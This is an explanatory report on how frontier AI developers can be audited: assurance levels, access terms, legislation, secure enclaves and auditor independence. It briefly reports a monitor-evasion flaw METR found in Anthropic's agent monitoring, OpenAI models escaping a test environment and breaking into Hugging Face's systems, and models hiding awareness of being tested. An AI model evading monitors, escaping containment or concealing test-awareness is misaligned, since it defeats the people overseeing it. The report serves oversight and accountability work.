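An auditor can find a claim unsupported without showing that it is false. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using some non-public material. In the original version of its review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim, though the risk may well have been very low. The fault was in how the evidence supported the conclusion, so another benchmark score would not have revealed it.

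People disagree about which reviews count as audits. Brundage and colleagues include METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels, though they acknowledge that people in some other fields would not call such limited work an audit. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

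### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its new chatbot gives novices no material help in making biological weapons, and that the company followed its own safety policy before release. An auditor following Brundage and colleagues' recommendations would check both claims roughly as follows.

The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. A single audit can cover less, as long as its report lists what the auditor left out and why. Here the audit might cover biological misuse of the public chatbot but not a version with fewer filters that the developer supplies to laboratories. The auditor should be free to widen the scope later, because some problems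 emerge only during the audit and because a developer could otherwise arrange an audit of only its safest product.

Auditors also need criteria, which define what the developer must have done. These can come from laws, technical standards, industry practice or the developer's own policy. Suppose the policy requires the chatbot's filters to block 95% of hazardous requests in a set test, and a named executive to approve the release. An auditor can check both. But if the policy required only 60%, a developer with much weaker filters would pass. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier systems.

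The access terms set out which documents, systems and staff the auditor can see, how the auditor must protect secrets, and who settles disputes. If the developer withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against the developer, as auditors in other fields do.

The auditor then gathers evidence. To check the filters, they rerun some of the developer's tests, try new attacks, and confirm that customers use the version the developer tested. To check the approval, they read the records and interview the people involved. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for an earlier review Anthropic had supplied a version of its report with five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

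Auditors can rarely check everything, so they take samples. Suppose the developer changed its filters 200 times in a year, and 10 of those changes skipped a required safety check. An auditor who examines 20 changes at random has about a 34% chance of missing all 10. If the auditor examines 60, the chance falls below 3%. If the developer chooses which changes the auditor sees, even a sample of 60 may be of very little use.

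The developer can comment on the draft findings before the auditor finishes. Suppose the auditor reports in the draft that the filters blocked only 91% of requests, and the developer shows that some of the requests went to an old filter by mistake. The auditor should correct the figure, but should refuse if the developer merely asks for 91% to be described as "strong". Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the developer's objections so that readers of the final report can see how the auditor dealt with them.

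The report then gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusion, the reasoning and any recommendations. For the chatbot, the auditor might conclude that the executive approved the release as the policy required, but that the filters fell short of 95%. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach a similar conclusion. The company's board, its senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. The public gets a summary or a redacted version, and ideally the auditor confirms that it is fair.

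### When a conclusion expires

The chatbot's auditor examined one version of the model with one set of filters. If the developer gives the chatbot a new tool the following week, the conclusion may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. A material change would suspend or downgrade the conclusion until the auditor had reviewed it. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amended certificate.

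An auditor might examine a company's decision-making once or twice a year, but review a new model or a serious incident immediately. A product's behaviour can change slightly on any day, so Brundage and colleagues want software to monitor it continuously.

It is hard to decide which changes to a system are material to an audit's conclusion. A developer that updates its system every two weeks will make about four updates during an eight-week audit. If every update invalidated the conclusion, it would be out of date before publication, but if only a new model did, the developer could relax a filter and keep its clean report. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. Until they do, an auditor can probably offer no more than a fixed end date and a list of conditions for its conclusion.

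### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ partly in how much access auditors have to the model. Access can be black-box (only the model's outputs), grey-box (some of its internals) or white-box (all of its internals, including the weights).

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could conclude |
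|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, including its written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | They found no glaring problems in this system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; safety documents, decision records, some training data, staff in several departments | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release policy in the areas examined |
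| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody is using an entirely new way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography is sound | The company is keeping to its commitments, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat |

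At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppy work but would probably miss deliberate deception. A clean AAL-1 report is therefore of little use to someone who suspects the company is lying. The levels describe the depth of the audit, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors had tried only AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become possible in the first half of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. One obstacle is that auditors have to know that nothing important is missing. To rule out a secret training run, they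 would have to account for the company's use of computing power, which is technically difficult. An employee could also carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

They roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

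The levels are useful for stating what an auditor did, but there is little evidence yet on how accurate auditors' conclusions are. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, the equivalent of a test's reproducibility. If auditors often disagreed, a higher-level audit would involve more work but might not give a more reliable answer.

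### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor who assesses one product accurately can still misjudge the risk from the company that makes it. Developers run many models at once, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the public chatbot may be the best controlled of these.

Parts of a system that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm as an agent, through a long series of steps that each look innocent. A company can also protect its product well but its weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

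They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of hardware use can reveal unannounced training runs. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what they stood to gain from it, helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

This is a good argument against treating a product audit as a verdict on the company, but it less clearly shows that every audit should cover everything. Brundage and colleagues accept that a company-wide view is hard to achieve and that researchers still have to develop a standard method for combining findings into one judgement. An auditor with a few weeks and a small team may learn more by examining one important system closely and stating plainly what they left out.

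### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026, METR tried a company-wide assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined each company's internal use of AI agents, whatever the model, but only for the risk that agents might start operating without people's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any product release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that, for this kind of risk, periodic assessments of a company are much more promising than assessments of one model when it goes on sale. The reasoning is sound, since a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

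For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources.

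METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

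| Question | Answer in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Who chose which non-public facts to publish? | Each company, for facts about itself |
| Who wrote the conclusions? | METR |
| Could a company block the public report? | No |
| Could a company withdraw? | Yes, without any public notice, until it approved the use of its information |
| Did METR disclose every redaction? | No, only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |

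METR disclosed these limits in the report. It states at the start that, except where noted, it knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement, and that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relations with them, and that this affected the pilot's design and decisions made during it. METR nonetheless stands by its conclusions.

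Under this arrangement, METR controlled its conclusions but not all the facts it could use to justify them. The companies' right to leave silently is probably the more serious weakness, because a company that expected a damaging report could have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. METR writes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. By Brundage and colleagues' criteria, the pilot seems closest to AAL-1 in its length and reliance on company-provided information, though its company-wide view is more typical of AAL-2.

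### Should every frontier developer have an audit?

METR believes the whole industry should adopt periodic outside assessment of the risks from AI that companies use internally. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, is more cautious. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes such work as useful "in appropriate contexts" and as a complement to a developer's internal safety work.

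The Forum lists three roles for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods. They can also supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks, which is closer to consultancy than to an audit. Developers choose the timing and depth of an assessment based on the risk, the assessors' qualifications and how close the model is to a dangerous capability. The Forum suggests that a targeted check may be enough for a model far from any such capability.

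One reason for this caution is that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and they use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Another is that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and may require access to its trade secrets.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits work best when every frontier developer is audited. If audits are optional, careless companies can avoid an expense that careful ones take on. An accident at a careless company could then damage trust in the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged trust in nuclear power. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the Forum represents companies that would face audits and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research.

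The main problem with the Forum's position is that the developer decides which contexts are appropriate. A developer's belief that its model is far from a threshold is one of the claims that most needs checking. For example, Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research rested largely on its own staff's impressions.

Cost is a weak objection to requiring audits of the largest companies. A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.12% of that revenue. The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection, because a sudden requirement could produce many shallow audits. The shortage justifies phasing in a requirement, but not leaving the decision to developers indefinitely.

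### What is binding in December 2026

Governments have so far mostly required developers to disclose information about their safety work. Of the measures below, only the Illinois law requires annual audits, starting in 2028.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Provision on outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | In effect, but voluntary to sign | Independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions |
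| California's SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part; no compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law since July 2026, with effect from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from January 2028 |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Proposal, November 2026 | Compulsory outside testing, and evaluators inside companies |
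| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Voluntary declaration, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can sign the Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks they have already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. This commitment covers tests of the model, not checks on whether the company followed its own policies.

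California came close to requiring audits. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law instead requires large developers to state whether third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so a developer that used none can say so. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

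The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

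The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can impose security rules, such as a ban on copying documents. The auditor's report must cover the audit's methods, the company's internal controls, any material departures from the law, and any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

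This goes substantially beyond disclosure, but the law leaves much open. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a weak framework is easier to satisfy. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has not yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI. The law does not require auditors to state a level of assurance, and a company could release and replace several models between annual audits.

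Auditors have to check compliance with a section of the law that also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. On a plain reading, they may therefore have to consider whether the company's public claims were misleading, as well as whether it followed its procedures.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty, which also applies to skipping the audit, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine could therefore be no more than the cost of an AAL-2 audit, so the law's effect will depend partly on whether companies fear bad publicity and repeated fines. The article also notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. If the law survives, it may have influence well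 beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws are already a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

More proposals are under discussion. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans, and warns that effective assessment is still an unsolved technical and policy problem. Representative Daniel Didech, the chief House sponsor of SB 315, introduced a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. As introduced, it combined third-party audits of large frontier developers with safety plans for large chatbot providers.

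Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that goes further than any of the state laws. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. An evaluator inside a company could see problems during development that an annual auditor would learn about months later, if at all.

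Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call's promise of outside testing "where appropriate" is close to the Frontier Model Forum's position, and neither specifies who decides when testing is appropriate.

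## How can auditors get enough access without exposing secrets?

The Illinois law will require developers to give auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for their work. Those could include a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Developers fear that someone will steal the weights and that competitors will learn how they build and train their models. Evaluators have their own secrets, mainly their test questions, which could end up in the next model's training data if the developer saw them.

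*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as a situation where the evaluator needs something from the model's owner that the owner wants to hide, and the owner also needs something from the evaluator that the evaluator wants to hide.

The overlap of P_M and R_E has obvious examples, such as the training data. GPT-4 once impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings of animals, but outsiders could not check whether it did. The overlap of P_E and R_M is less obvious. A developer wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets safely, and the simplest way to find out is to watch the evaluator work. Watching also reveals the test questions,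 which the developer has no real need to read.

Evaluators may also want to hide how they score a test. If a developer knows that evaluators will measure only the share of harmful requests a filter catches, the developer can get a perfect score with a filter that blocks everything.

Evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the developer's servers, and have to trust the developer's promise not to keep them. That is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators have little bargaining power while external testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse the test.

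One of the two main objections to keeping tests secret is that nobody can check their quality. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could assess the evaluators instead. The other is that developers know their models best and could help. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model and accept that the evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew.

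The argument is convincing for tests that evaluators want to reuse. It is weaker for audits in general, because an auditor who reads approval records or interviews staff has no test questions to keep secret.

### What each kind of access can show

For each kind of access to a model, the table gives an invented example of a claim an auditor could support and one they could not.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
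|---|---|---|
| Black-box: the auditor sends prompts and reads the outputs | With its filters off, this version answered 60% of our hazardous questions correctly | No prompt could get more out of it |
| Grey-box: the auditor also sees some internals, such as the probability of each token, or can train the model further | Further training on 1,000 examples removes the model's refusals | The model has no hidden trigger that changes its behaviour |
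| White-box: the auditor can examine and alter all the internals | The model misbehaves more often when we suppress its internal signals of being in a test | Customers get this model with the filters that the company described |

Token probabilities can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening its reply to a dangerous request with three particular tokens that signal agreement. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that opening at least once. A grey-box tester can look up the probability of each token in turn and multiply them, for example 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001. This takes one run, although the result applies only to that exact wording.

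The same probabilities can reveal trade secrets, because an evaluator can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). White-box access carries greater risks, though an evaluator can get much of it without receiving a copy of the weights.

### Information and time

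Evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (ALs) that cover all of these. The ALs describe what a developer provides, whereas the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training and the model's unedited reasoning | Hidden instructions, safety measures, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
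| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, further training and the filters' responses | Adds the methods of internal tests and the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activity and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the EU's Code of Practice, which considers that period appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so by that measure their access fell short of even AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that fail. If evaluators get more time, however, the developer may delay the release or change the model before the evaluation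 is finished.

Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access, and no company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. Companies sometimes shared very little about their internal tests. In one case, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. But OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and known weaknesses.

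The survey relied on public information up to January 2026, so it may have missed private arrangements. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They also argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. For instance, extra documents won't help much in finding a hidden trigger, and white-box access is of little use to an auditor who has only three days.

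### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have deeper access mainly because a model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. In one Anthropic analysis, a method that translates a model's internal activity into text detected signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Apollo also argues that safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal.

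Apollo asks for the model's unedited reasoning, the ability to train it further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal activity as it produces each answer. If a developer suppresses a model's awareness of being tested during its own evaluations, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

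Apollo would benefit from this access, since it provides such evaluations. Parity is still a sensible rule, because the audited company has already built the tools and judged them useful. It does not settle what to do when the company's own tests are too shallow.

### Working inside the company

The least technical way to protect secrets is to have auditors examine them where they are kept. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, the other side's experts can read source code only on the owner's secured computers, and they cannot take copies away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar rules for AI, including company-managed devices, supervision, and checks on anything that leaves the building.

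Evaluators inside a company can find problems that outsiders could not. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one software setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. According to METR, this flaw was very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

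Some incidents also happen long before a model goes on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing such incidents, but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified them.

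In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive.

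On-site work protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. An evaluator who runs private questions on the company's machines may expose those questions, just as sending them over the internet could. The public also has to trust the evaluator's account of what happened on site.

### Interfaces and secure enclaves

A structured interface lets an evaluator study a model remotely without receiving its weights. The evaluator sends an instruction, such as a request for the model's internal activity on a given prompt, and software on the developer's servers runs it and returns the result. The developer can limit and log each request. The results show how a model responded but don't prove which model it was, and the developer can still read the evaluator's questions.

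A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, can address both problems. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
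2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory.
3. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.
4. The chip signs a report of these hashes. Each user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones before sending any data. This check is called remote attestation.

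Users can't tell from a hash alone what the enclave's software does. Its developers therefore publish source code that always compiles to the same program, so anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular set of programs, but not that those programs are free of security holes. Users also have to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and write sound code for the lowest layers, which it keeps closed-source. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees.

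In 2024 some of the same researchers tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data. Bucknall and colleagues noted that this prototype revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. In the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues ran Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Their method lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.

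The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree to use an enclave for a real model and a real private test. But Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran on, so evaluators had to rely more heavily on the chip manufacturer than if an unrelated company had supplied the computers. The slowdown from using an enclave seems small. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 source for a figure of under 5%.

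*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes going further by attaching devices to AI chips. These devices could prove that a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Hashes are also useful without an enclave. Before a test, a developer can publish the hash of a model's weights, and an evaluator can publish the hash of the questions, with a long random number added so that nobody can guess the questions from the hash. These hashes are called cryptographic commitments, and if either side later reveals its file, anyone can check that it is the same file. A commitment to the questions shows that the evaluator did not drop awkward ones after seeing the results. Commitments don't show that the questions were good or that the developer ran the committed model.

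A zero-knowledge proof can fill the last of these gaps. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model, and expresses the calculation as a long list of equations. It then produces a short proof that the committed weights satisfy the equations for that input and output. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. To prove a score, the developer would have to prove every answer and the grading. If another language model does the grading, its calculations need a proof too.

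*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) presents a system of this kind that splits the proof into one piece per layer of the model. The system hides the weights from the auditor but does not hide the auditor's prompt from the developer, so it solves only half of the mutual privacy problem.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute the proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Language models need a separate run for each token they write. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the slightly larger Llama-2-13B. At that rate, a test with 200 such answers would take about ten years, though many machines could share the work.

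Methods that need less computation prove less. The lightweight protocol takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a run and about 12 to verify it, but it reveals only the values along a path through the network, so the auditor does not check every step. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), certifying the outcome of a model's training takes 41 to 59 seconds, and checking the proof takes under half a second. The proof covers a single pass through the model, far less than a full safety test. Of these methods, only enclaves currently look practical for testing a large model on a private benchmark.

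### A double-blind evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator has 200 private questions on laboratory biology, and a developer wants to keep its weights secret. They could combine commitments with the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. The evaluator publishes a hash of the questions, answer key and grading program, with a random number added.
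2. One of them rents a server and starts an enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privileges.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it against the expected software. Each request includes a new random number, so the server cannot send an old report.
4. Each side uploads a mock version of its material, such as a toy model or some harmless questions, so the other can check that its code works.
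5. They review each other's code, with secret parts blacked out. Once both approve, they send the real weights and questions through encrypted connections.
6. The enclave recomputes the hashes, confirms that they match the published ones, runs the model and grades its answers.
7. It releases a signed result with both hashes and a score, say 124 correct out of 200. It then shuts down and destroys its temporary keys.
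8. The evaluator publishes the score as 62%, give or take 7 points for the choice of questions, along with the hashes, the software version and the test settings.

This method hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, but it also prevents both from reading the answers. The safety institutes that disagreed over GSM8K found their mistakes by reading one another's logs. Without that check, a fault such as cutting off long answers could go unnoticed. The evaluator can reduce this risk by first running the same code on a public model and reading those answers. The method is also much better suited to a fixed list of questions than to an expert who wants to follow up on a strange reply.

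### Is it the model that people use?

The signed result shows that a model with a particular hash scored 62%, but not that customers get that model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could have a commercial reason to swap versions, since the version that does best in a safety test may not be the most useful product. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, so that outsiders can at least match a result to a product.

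For stronger evidence, the servers that customers use could run in enclaves too and attest to the hash of the weights they load. The attestation would also have to cover the filters, hidden instructions and tools, because these can greatly change how the same weights behave. Even a harmless change, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, would change the hash, so the developer would have to explain the change or repeat the test.

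Even then, a developer could attest to some servers and send part of its traffic to others. Auditors could pose as ordinary customers and check requests at random. If 5% of requests went to a different model, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60). But this works only if the company can't recognise the auditors and the check is reliable. *DiFR* proposes a method for checking which model a provider runs, despite small variations between runs of the same model.

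### Legal access for researchers without a contract

Researchers without an agreement can test only public products, and a company's terms may forbid even that. A safe harbour is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The policies for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to bypass safeguards, even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software have better protection, from company promises and US Justice Department policy.

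The case for safe harbours is strong because they let many more people look for problems and require little from developers. But a researcher's attempt to extract dangerous information looks just like a criminal's. Developers could ask researchers to register or to report flaws privately first, but registration would make it easier for developers to watch their tests. Safe harbours also don't give researchers access to internal documents or unreleased models.

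A court can also order a company to hand over what invited evaluators wrote, as when a US federal court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer might therefore limit what evaluators see. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle such orders. They accept that developers will still have to bear much of the risk of disclosure, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

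### Access is not evidence

By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators in. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the results are useful. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that access does not guarantee good evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days inside OpenAI that summer, but they could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

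Even with complete records, an auditor can miss serious incidents. Suppose a company's logs contain three, and the auditor's search has a 50% chance of detecting each one. If the detections are independent, the search has a 12.5% chance of missing all three. The auditor could estimate the search's detection rate by planting fake incidents and counting how many it finds.

Readers also need to know what the auditor could not examine. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose their methods and the nature of their access. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the limits of its work at OpenAI, so if it reports no sign of a problem, readers should be able to tell whether it looked where one was likely to appear.

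## What keeps auditors independent, and do companies act on their findings?

Auditors with excellent access can still reach biased conclusions if they depend on the company they audit. In most industries the company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a customer. AI evaluators who take no fee have a similar conflict of interest, because the company decides whether they get access again.

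### How honest auditors can give biased results

This conflict can distort the results even if every auditor reports exactly what it measured. Suppose a developer's policy requires its filters to block 95% of hazardous requests, and the true rate is 93%. If an auditor's estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, it will come out at 95% or higher about 16% of the time. If the developer can get trial results from five auditors and hire the one with the best result, its chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%.

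The conflict can also affect an auditor's judgement. AI audits involve many borderline decisions, such as whether an agent that half-completed a harmful task failed the test. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if the fees influenced the ratings.

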